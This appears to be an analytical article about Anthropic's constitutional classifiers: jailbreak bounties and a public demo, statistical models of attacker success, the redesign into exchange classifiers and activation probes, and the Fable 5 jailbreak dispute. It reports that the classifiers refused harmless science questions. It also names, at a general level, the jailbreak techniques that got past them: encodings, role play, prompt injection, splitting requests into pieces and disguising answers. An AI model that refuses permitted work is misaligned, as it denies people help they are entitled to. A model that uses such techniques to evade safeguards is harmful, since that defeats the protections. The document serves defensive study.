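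Nobody tested the same participants on the same questions without the classifiers, so the demo alone cannot show how much effort the classifiers added. Other evidence suggests they added a lot. Widely known methods such as many-shot jailbreaking work on models without classifiers, yet Sharma and colleagues found none of them among the successful reports in the bounty. An attacker could often jailbreak an unguarded model in minutes by copying a published prompt, whereas the demo's participants had to adapt old methods or develop new ones.

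Alex Robey, who studies jailbreaks at Carnegie Mellon University, told MIT Technology Review that the paper's tests had "clearly demonstrated robustness" against attacks that bypass most other production models. Yuekang Li of the University of New South Wales predicted that people could easily get past the classifiers by writing to the model in cipher. Ciphers and other encodings did prove to be among the most successful techniques in the demo, but nobody passed all eight levels in the first five days, so Li overstated how easy it would be, at least for the full set of questions.

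Anthropic obtained a universal jailbreak for $20,000 within five days of offering that sum, which is little money for a well-funded group, but another buyer might not get the same price. The winners were helping a company fix its product, and they received public credit. Many would presumably refuse to sell the method to someone who wanted a chemical weapon, and that buyer could not easily advertise for help.

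The extra effort needed to get past the classifiers may stop an impatient novice but barely slow a patient, skilled team. This partly supports Anthropic's approach, because the company was mainly concerned about people with only basic technical training. However, a novice who obtained someone else's jailbreak would avoid most of that effort.

Robey, who developed SmoothLLM, a defence that uses random noise to disrupt jailbreaks, thought models are best protected by several different, overlapping defences. This is close to Anthropic's conclusion. Dennis Klinkhammer, a machine-learning researcher at FOM University of Applied Sciences in Cologne, valued synthetic training data because it lets developers update safeguards quickly. He may be right, but the challenge could not test this because the classifiers stayed the same throughout the week.

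Robey, who had taken part in the 2024 bounty, also told MIT Technology Review that the system "would frequently refuse" basic, harmless questions about subjects such as biology and chemistry. Anthropic replied that newer versions produced fewer false positives.

Both statements fit the refusal rates in the paper, which fell sharply between the prototype and the later chemical-weapons system. Anthropic has not published a refusal rate for the demo, which resisted jailbreaks for five days, so outsiders cannot tell how much the same system would have inconvenienced harmless users in a product.

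The Decoder and Anthropic could both be right because they applied different standards:

| Standard | Result in the demo |
|---|---|
| Nobody gets detailed answers to all eight questions | Four entrants did |
| Nobody finds a universal jailbreak | One entrant did, and another came close |
| A complete pass takes much more effort than it would without classifiers | Probably met, but Anthropic ran no comparison without them |
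| Attackers cannot consistently extract dangerous information from a system with monitoring and updates | Not tested |

The Decoder applied the first standard and Anthropic the third. Neither applied the fourth, which is the closest to what Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy would require for a more dangerous model, so their accounts don't settle whether a system built around these classifiers would have been safe enough.

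In January 2026, Anthropic judged the first classifiers by the second standard. It wrote that they "came close" to preventing universal jailbreaks, since participants in a bug bounty had found only one. That fairly describes how rare such discoveries were, but it is a generous assessment because an attacker who has one universal jailbreak doesn't need another.

### Willison's objection to the target

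Writing about the 2024 bounty, Willison objected that a jailbreak that worked on only some of the questions would still have "demonstrated concerning gaps" in the protection. The objection also applies to the demo, whose larger prize was for a universal jailbreak. Anthropic partly addressed it by offering a smaller prize for passing every level with any methods, and by publishing how many people passed each level. But only complete passes earned money, and the claim that the system resisted for five days leaves out partial successes in that time.

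The best reply to Willison is the paper's model of a weapons project as a chain of steps, in which Sharma and colleagues give a guarded attacker a 60% chance of a fully detailed answer at each step. If a project has ten steps and the chances are independent, the probability of getting a detailed answer at every step is:

0.6^10 ≈ 0.006, or 0.6%

Someone who can get the model to answer most of the questions will therefore rarely get answers to all of them, so a method that works on every question is much more valuable than one that works on only some.

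But 0.6% makes the defence look better than it does in the full model, where a half-detailed answer still gives a 50% chance of completing a step. With the model's average success rates per step, 77% for a guarded attacker and 95% for an unguarded one, ten steps give:

Guarded: 0.77^10 ≈ 7.3%

Unguarded: 0.95^10 ≈ 59.9%

The classifiers reduce an attacker's chance of success about eightfold. An attacker facing them is 12 times as likely to complete the project as to get ten fully detailed answers, entirely because of partial information, the kind of leak that worried Willison.

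### Where the step model breaks down

The model treats the steps as independent, as if the attacker's luck with one question had no bearing on the next. In practice, someone who finds a way past the classifiers will reuse it. Suppose that 60% of attackers have a method that gets a fully detailed answer at every step, while the other 40% get a half-detailed answer every time. The average at each step is the same as before, but the chance that a randomly chosen attacker completes ten steps is:

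0.6 × 0.95^10 + 0.4 × 0.5^10 ≈ 36%

That is almost five times the 7.3% from the independent version. The 60% who succeed so often are, in effect, the people with a universal jailbreak. The model therefore gives a good reason to concentrate on universal jailbreaks, but its reassuring results apply only to attackers who don't have one, and one team had one by the end of the demo. Passing the grader does not establish that this team's method gave answers as detailed as an unguarded AI's, but if it did, the classifiers would have given no protection against that team in this model.

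The model also assumes the attacker gets only one try at each step. Allowing one retry with the same chance of success raises the guarded attacker's chance per step from 77% to 1 − 0.23², or about 94.7%. Over ten steps, the guarded attacker then succeeds about 58% of the time and the unguarded one about 97.5%, which reduces the classifiers' advantage from eightfold to less than twofold.

A retry in real life would be less useful than this. A person who failed because of a bad answer might get another bad answer, and a failed experiment with dangerous chemicals could be expensive or fatal. Anthropic's argument that attackers must test answers by following them relies on these risks, so its strength depends largely on how many failures an attacker can withstand.

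Assuming that all steps are equally difficult overstates the attacker's chance of success. If five questions always yield detailed answers and the other five do so only 20% of the time, the average is still 60%, but the chance of getting detailed answers to all ten falls to 0.2^5, or about 0.03%. When the steps are independent and the average stays the same, any variation in difficulty lowers the chance of getting them all. The bounty's questions varied widely in difficulty, so on this point the paper's calculation probably understates the protection.

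That conclusion holds only if the attacker needs the guarded model for every step, and most projects would probably not be like that. Someone might learn several steps from textbooks, other chatbots or a university course and need help with just one. If that person has a 95% chance at each of nine steps without the model, everything turns on the tenth. With the paper's 5% chance of success for a step on which the model gives no useful answer, the figures are:

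Tenth question refused: 0.95^9 × 0.05 ≈ 3.2%

Tenth question answered in detail: 0.95^10 ≈ 59.9%

The answer to one question makes the project 19 times as likely to succeed. This attacker would gain as much from a jailbreak that worked only on that question as from a universal one, and nothing from one that worked only on the other nine. Willison's objection is strongest here, because one can infer little about a jailbreak's danger from the number of questions it unlocks without knowing which questions they are.

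It is hard to judge whether the demo followed the paper's advice to choose questions that a malicious user would need answered, because Anthropic has not published a full list of the demo's questions or said which of them represented a difficult step. The first question, on safety precautions, was evidently not a bottleneck.

Willison also made a simpler argument that does not depend on weapons projects. He argued that a partial jailbreak shows that the classifiers fail to recognise some kinds of harmful exchange, and that an attacker can build on that failure. The demo slightly supports this, because Leike announced a complete pass without a universal jailbreak before Anthropic confirmed a universal one, although there is no evidence that one entrant's work led to the other's.

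Anthropic has kept its original target but now also records smaller failures. The red teaming in *Constitutional Classifiers++* again tested whether any attack could get fully detailed answers to all eight target questions. In its summary of that work, Anthropic also reports the number of high-risk vulnerabilities per thousand attempts, which would include a serious jailbreak that worked on only some questions. With Claude Fable 5, a later model, the company published a draft framework for rating how severe a jailbreak is.

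### What outside testers added

HackerOne read the challenge as proof that outside testers are valuable. In an article the month after the demo, it wrote that the techniques of the winners and other participants had helped strengthen Claude's protections. It said these techniques had exposed "fringe cases" and areas for Anthropic to re-examine, and had confirmed where the safeguards worked. Dane Sherrets, a HackerOne architect, praised the researchers for pursuing "flaws others might miss".

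HackerOne had a commercial reason to say so, since it runs such programmes as a business and had worked with Anthropic on this one. Critics had described the same help as unpaid labour for a company's product. HackerOne's claim that the work had already strengthened Claude also went beyond the published evidence, since Anthropic had said in February only that it would use the findings in future versions.

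The four kinds of technique that succeeded were not new either. Participants in the 2024 bounty had already used encodings, role play and prompt injection, and often scored well by rewording questions to sound innocent. These were not fringe cases, though participants in the 2025 challenge may have combined or applied them in ways Anthropic had not foreseen. The published descriptions are too general to show whether they did.

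The universal jailbreak is better evidence for HackerOne's view. In the automated tests, no single transformation had worked on every question, which Sharma and colleagues took as a sign of protection against universal jailbreaks. If the demo used the same system or a similar one, a two-person team that could adapt its prompts showed within a week that this sign was unreliable.

HackerOne's article could easily make that discovery seem more dramatic than it was, because its "single input" definition suggests one fixed text that unlocks everything, whereas Anthropic meant a strategy. The article also says the questions covered CBRN topics, although Anthropic had limited them to chemical weapons.

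The result is weaker evidence on whether the contest had to be open to everyone. Outsiders had tested the classifiers before February. The bounty's participants attacked one prototype, and Anthropic thanked the security companies Haize Labs and Gray Swan and the UK AI Safety Institute for red teaming others. A small group of invited specialists might have found the same universal jailbreak, perhaps sooner, but Anthropic has not published a test in which invited experts and an open crowd attacked the same version of the defence.

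## How the classifiers were redesigned and retested

After the public demo, Anthropic went back to using invited testers. It added constitutional classifiers to its released models, then rebuilt them to evaluate each answer together with its prompt. It published tests of the new design in January 2026. That summer, a dispute over a later model, Claude Fable 5, was largely about what should count as a serious jailbreak.

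### From bounty to product

In spring 2025, Anthropic ran another invitation-only bounty with HackerOne, which ended on 18 May. Participants attacked an updated version of the classifiers on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and could earn up to $25,000 for a verified universal jailbreak on CBRN topics (Anthropic, 2025). The company brought back researchers from the 2024 bounty and accepted new applications. It was developing the classifiers to help meet the ASL-3 Deployment Standard.

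On 22 May, Anthropic moved the participants to a new programme on Claude Opus 4. It also began accepting reports from people who had seen universal jailbreaks for biological threats on social media or forums, to address the risk of novices copying them.

Anthropic has since deployed all its recent frontier models with classifiers that block harmful chemical and biological use, according to its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and its less restricted counterpart, Claude Mythos 5.

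### Judging an answer with its prompt

The original output classifier scored an answer without seeing the prompt, so an answer could look harmless on its own but be harmful as a reply to the question. For example, "Forty minutes, then let it cool" could be about a cake or a candle.

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues identify two kinds of attack that got past the older classifiers. In one, the attacker splits a harmful request into pieces, scatters them among harmless-looking material and has the model reassemble them. In the other, the attacker gets the model to disguise its answer, sometimes so thoroughly that it makes sense only when read with the prompt.

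The researchers credit "additional testing" for these discoveries and do not mention the demo. The demo may have contributed, since encodings and harmless replacement words were among the most successful techniques used in it, and both can disguise an answer. Anthropic has not said that the demo caused the redesign.

The remedy was an exchange classifier. It first checks the prompt alone, as an input classifier does. While Claude writes, it checks the answer in small batches of tokens, each time in the context of the whole conversation. Storing the computation done on the prompt keeps the compute for these repeated checks manageable. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues needed no new training method, because their ordinary input classifier also worked well as an exchange classifier.

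Checking both the prompt and the response also helps a classifier catch harmful requests split into pieces. The pieces may look harmless in the prompt, but when the model starts to put them together, the result often resembles the ciphers that input classifiers are already trained to block.

The exchange classifier took about 50% more compute to run than the older pair. The older pair used a classifier built from Claude 3.5 Haiku to check prompts and a smaller model to check answers, whereas the exchange classifier used the Haiku-sized model for both.

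### Escalating suspicious exchanges

To reduce the computation required, the researchers arranged two classifiers in a cascade. The first, which uses less computation, screens every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a more accurate second classifier, which determines whether to block them. A false alarm at the first stage uses some extra computing time but doesn't inconvenience the user, so the first classifier can flag far more exchanges than a classifier that refuses requests itself.

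In the version the researchers tested, the first classifier was about a third as expensive as the second and passed on about 10% of traffic. If checking an exchange costs one unit at the first stage and three at the second, the average cost is:

1 + 0.10 × 3 = 1.3 units

Running the second classifier on everything would take three units of compute. The cascade takes 1.3, a saving of a little more than half. The first stage accounts for 1 of those 1.3 units, or 77%, which matches the researchers' figure. Newer models and more efficient software contributed the rest of a 5.4-fold reduction in compute from the single exchange classifier.

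In a cascade, an attack that the first classifier misses never reaches the second. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues therefore set the first classifier's threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of attacks in their internal collections. This protects well against similar attacks, but the protection against new ones is less certain.

### Reading the model's activations

The final version replaces the first-stage classifier with a probe, a small calculation on numbers that Claude produces anyway. As a language model processes each token, its layers compute long lists of numbers, called activations, that it uses to predict the next token. The probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds the results to get a score for harmfulness:

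z_k = W · a_k + b

Here a_k stands for the activations at token k, W for the weights and b for a constant. The researchers take activations from every layer, because probes that read fewer layers let more attacks through.

The calculation takes very little computing power. In the researchers' example, based on Google's Gemma 3 models, a probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while a small separate classifier needs about 8 billion, roughly 21,000 times as many.

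Training the probe raises the same problem as training the original output classifier, because labels for whole exchanges penalise low scores on harmless openings. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues made two changes. They average the scores over 16 consecutive tokens, so that one odd token does not trigger a block, and they give most of the weight in the loss to the positions where the averaged score is highest:

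L = Σ w_k · L_BCE(y, σ(m_k)), where w_k = exp(m_k/τ) / Σ_j exp(m_j/τ)

Here m_k is the averaged score at token k, y is again the label, and τ controls how strongly the weight concentrates on the highest scores. The researchers set τ to 1.

Suppose a harmful exchange begins innocently and turns harmful at the end, with averaged scores of −4, −2 and 3 at three positions. The weights are then about 0.001, 0.007 and 0.992. An ordinary average of the three losses would be about 2.06, nearly all of it from the opening, which the probe correctly scored as harmless. The weighted loss is only about 0.07. If the same scores came from a harmless exchange, the false alarm at the end would get almost all the weight, and the loss would rise to about 3.0. The weighted loss therefore barely penalizes the probe for giving an innocent opening a low score, but penalizes a confident mistake heavily.

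On about 7,000 exchanges from earlier red teaming, the probe stopped more attacks than the cascade's first-stage classifier and almost as many as the second. It also flagged more harmless scientific questions, a familiar cost for chemists. The probe and the separate classifiers tended to make different mistakes, so combining them worked better than using either alone. (The researchers chose the best mixture on the same data they used to measure it, which flatters the result somewhat.)

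In the finished system, the probe scores every exchange and escalates about 5.5% of them to a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5. The system then bases its decision on a weighted sum of the probe's score (55%) and the classifier's (45%). Because the probe reads the activations of the model it protects, Anthropic has to fit a new one to each model, whereas it can use the same separate classifier with different models.

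### Thirteen findings, then one

Invited red teamers attacked all four designs, with eight CBRN questions each time. An answer again passed if it had at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answer. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues call an attack high-risk if it gets passing answers to at least six of the eight questions.

| System | High-risk findings | Queries | Findings per million queries | Computing cost relative to the previous generation | Refusals on real traffic |
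|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 13 | 695,000 | 19 | 100% | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 9 | 150% | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 5 | 569,000 | 9 | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Production system with probe | 1 | 198,000 | 5 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

There is little doubt that the savings in compute are large, but the evidence for greater robustness is weaker because there were so few findings. If the production system were as easy to break as the previous generation, there would still be about a 15% chance of it having at most one of their 14 combined findings. For the exchange classifier, the equivalent chance of at most two findings is about 25%. The three newer designs together had eight findings in 993,000 queries, and a gap that large from the previous generation would arise by chance about 4.5% of the time. The new approach is probably more robust, but the table isn't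 enough to rank the three newer systems.

Anthropic also changed the rules for the last two systems. It replaced four of the questions, showed participants sample questions with their checklists, and raised the top reward to $35,000. These changes should have helped or encouraged attackers. But Anthropic also paid less for attacks that worked on fewer questions, which may have reduced the number of reports that answered six or seven questions.

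Four of the 13 findings against the previous generation got answers to all eight questions at half detail. The people who found them estimated that each took 27 hours on average. The exchange classifier had one such failure, which took 100 hours to find.

These numbers complicate Anthropic's claim, in a January 2026 post, that the first classifiers "came close" to preventing universal jailbreaks. The post mentioned one, found in a bug bounty, but not the four reported in the paper it introduced. These five may not belong in the same count, because the previous-generation system in the paper was a later implementation covering all of CBRN, and Anthropic has not published the demo's pass mark. The previous-generation system guarded Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the model also used in the spring 2025 bounty, so some or all of the 13 findings probably came from that bounty.

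Cunningham, Wei and colleagues report that no jailbreak of the cascade in the bounty answered every question at full detail, but they do not rule out one that answered every question at half detail. Unnamed experts outside the bounty also found universal jailbreaks of the cascade using automated tools.

Nobody found a jailbreak that got the production system to answer all eight questions, even at half detail, but attackers spent only an estimated 1,736 hours on it. By the calculation used for the 2024 bounty, this result is consistent with a true rate of up to one universal jailbreak per 580 hours. Attackers found one in the demo in about 3,700 hours, so the later test was too short to show that the production system resists universal jailbreaks better than the demo's defence did.

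In February 2026, Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues reported a fully automated way to develop universal jailbreaks against constitutional classifiers (*Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs*). They recommended watching for patterns across many requests, because searching for a jailbreak this way sets off many flags.

The production system refused harmless users less often, though the improvement is smaller than Anthropic's headline comparison implies. The company describes the system's 0.05% refusal rate as an 87% drop from the original 0.38%. But the 0.38% was the original system's increase in refusals over Claude alone, and that increase was statistically uncertain. Compared with the previous-generation system in the table, the drop is about a third, and the two intermediate designs refused even less. The 0.05% comes from a month of shadow deployment on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic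 in December 2025, in which the system ran on real conversations without controlling the answers.

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues also report that software bugs can create working jailbreaks, a problem Anthropic had already met in the 2024 bounty.

### The dispute over Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Its strongest new abilities included finding and exploiting software flaws, so most of the debate about its safeguards was about cybersecurity, not chemistry. When a classifier flags a request, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead, so the user gets a weaker answer where earlier systems would have refused.

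At launch, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that an external bug bounty had produced no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours. Outside organisations had found none on long tasks either, although the UK AI Security Institute had made progress towards one in a brief test. The bug bounty result is weaker evidence than it sounds, because 1,000 hours without a discovery would not be surprising even if the true rate were one per 330 hours. Anthropic wrote that preventing universal jailbreaks completely was probably impossible, and that it aimed to make them slow and costly enough to catch before anyone used them at scale.

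Anthropic had tightened its definition of a universal jailbreak since the demo. A universal jailbreak now had to let someone use the model "as if its safeguards were not present", and Anthropic contrasted it with methods that take extra work to adapt to each new situation. Hunter Senft-Grupp's borderline method from 2025, which needed substantial changes for some questions, would have been less likely to qualify.

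Pliny the Liberator, who had abandoned the 2025 demo after the interface bug, soon claimed to have broken Fable 5. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that Pliny published screenshots of answers on sensitive subjects, including cybersecurity and chemistry. Anthropic replied that Pliny had used prompts to bypass the model's own refusals but had not defeated the separate classifiers. It said that some of the answers had not come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general, publicly available information.

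The distinction is sound because the model's reluctance and the classifiers are different layers. An answer from another model would also fit a system that hands flagged requests to Opus 4.8, though SecurityWeek does not give that explanation. But Anthropic was judging its own product, and outsiders can't check either side's claims from screenshots. *Anthropic's Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* (2026), a two-sentence post on security technologist Bruce Schneier's blog, Schneier on Security, states that people had bypassed the restriction "within days" but does not define a bypass.

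A second claim, from Amazon researchers, had much larger consequences. They reported a way to get Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating how to exploit one. On 12 June the US government barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, Anthropic objected that a narrow potential jailbreak did not justify recalling a product, and repeated that no tester had found a universal jailbreak.

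Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model the company tested could write the same demonstration. Katie Moussouris, chief executive of Luta Security, supported the company's view. According to Techzine's *'Fix this code'*, she described herself as the only outside expert to have read the underlying report, and she saw ordinary defensive work in it and no jailbreak. She had also joined more than a hundred security experts in asking the government to reverse the ban.

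The government lifted the restrictions on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day with a new classifier. Anthropic said the classifier blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases but flagged more harmless requests during routine programming. The demo had not tested this kind of repair. The repair came quickly, but a well-known company had reported the technique, and a reported technique is easier to block than one an attacker keeps secret.

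### Grading severity

After the relaunch, Anthropic published its draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which it developed with partners including Amazon, Microsoft and Google. The scale runs from CJS-0, for merely informative findings, to CJS-4, for critical ones. Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below.

The score combines four ratings:

- how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond tools already available;
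- how many different offensive tasks it works on;
- how little effort and skill it takes to turn it into a working attack;
- how easily an attacker could obtain it.

If the first rating is zero, the jailbreak is classified as CJS-0. Otherwise, the sum of the ratings sets a minimum level, which reviewers can raise but not lower. For example, they might raise it if a narrow or unreliable jailbreak revealed one exceptionally dangerous vulnerability. This addresses some of Willison's objection about partial jailbreaks.

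The draft's new scale also measures answers against what an attacker could get elsewhere, whereas the demo's grader measured them against an unguarded Claude's. A jailbreak's rating can therefore fall even if the model doesn't change. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a software vulnerability that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that uncovered it then would have been serious, but one that does so today scores zero because every scanner detects it.

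The scale does not cover chemical weapons. If it were applied to them by analogy, an answer to the demo's first question would count for little, because DeepSeek's R1 answered that question without a jailbreak. Answers to the later questions are harder to judge this way, because someone would have to establish what a novice could find elsewhere and whether that information was correct.

With Fable 5, Anthropic also began keeping all traffic on models of this class for 30 days, partly to detect attacks spread over many requests, which a classifier judging one exchange at a time may miss. Business customers had not faced this requirement before, and Anthropic acknowledged that it had serious drawbacks for its dealings with them.

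By September 2026, Anthropic was describing jailbreaks by severity, reporting in the system card for Claude Fable 5.1 that it had no evidence of a "critical severity jailbreak". This does not mean it had found no universal jailbreak. The draft scale gives a score of zero for availability to a method that a trusted researcher discovers and keeps confidential, so even a universal jailbreak could be rated below critical.
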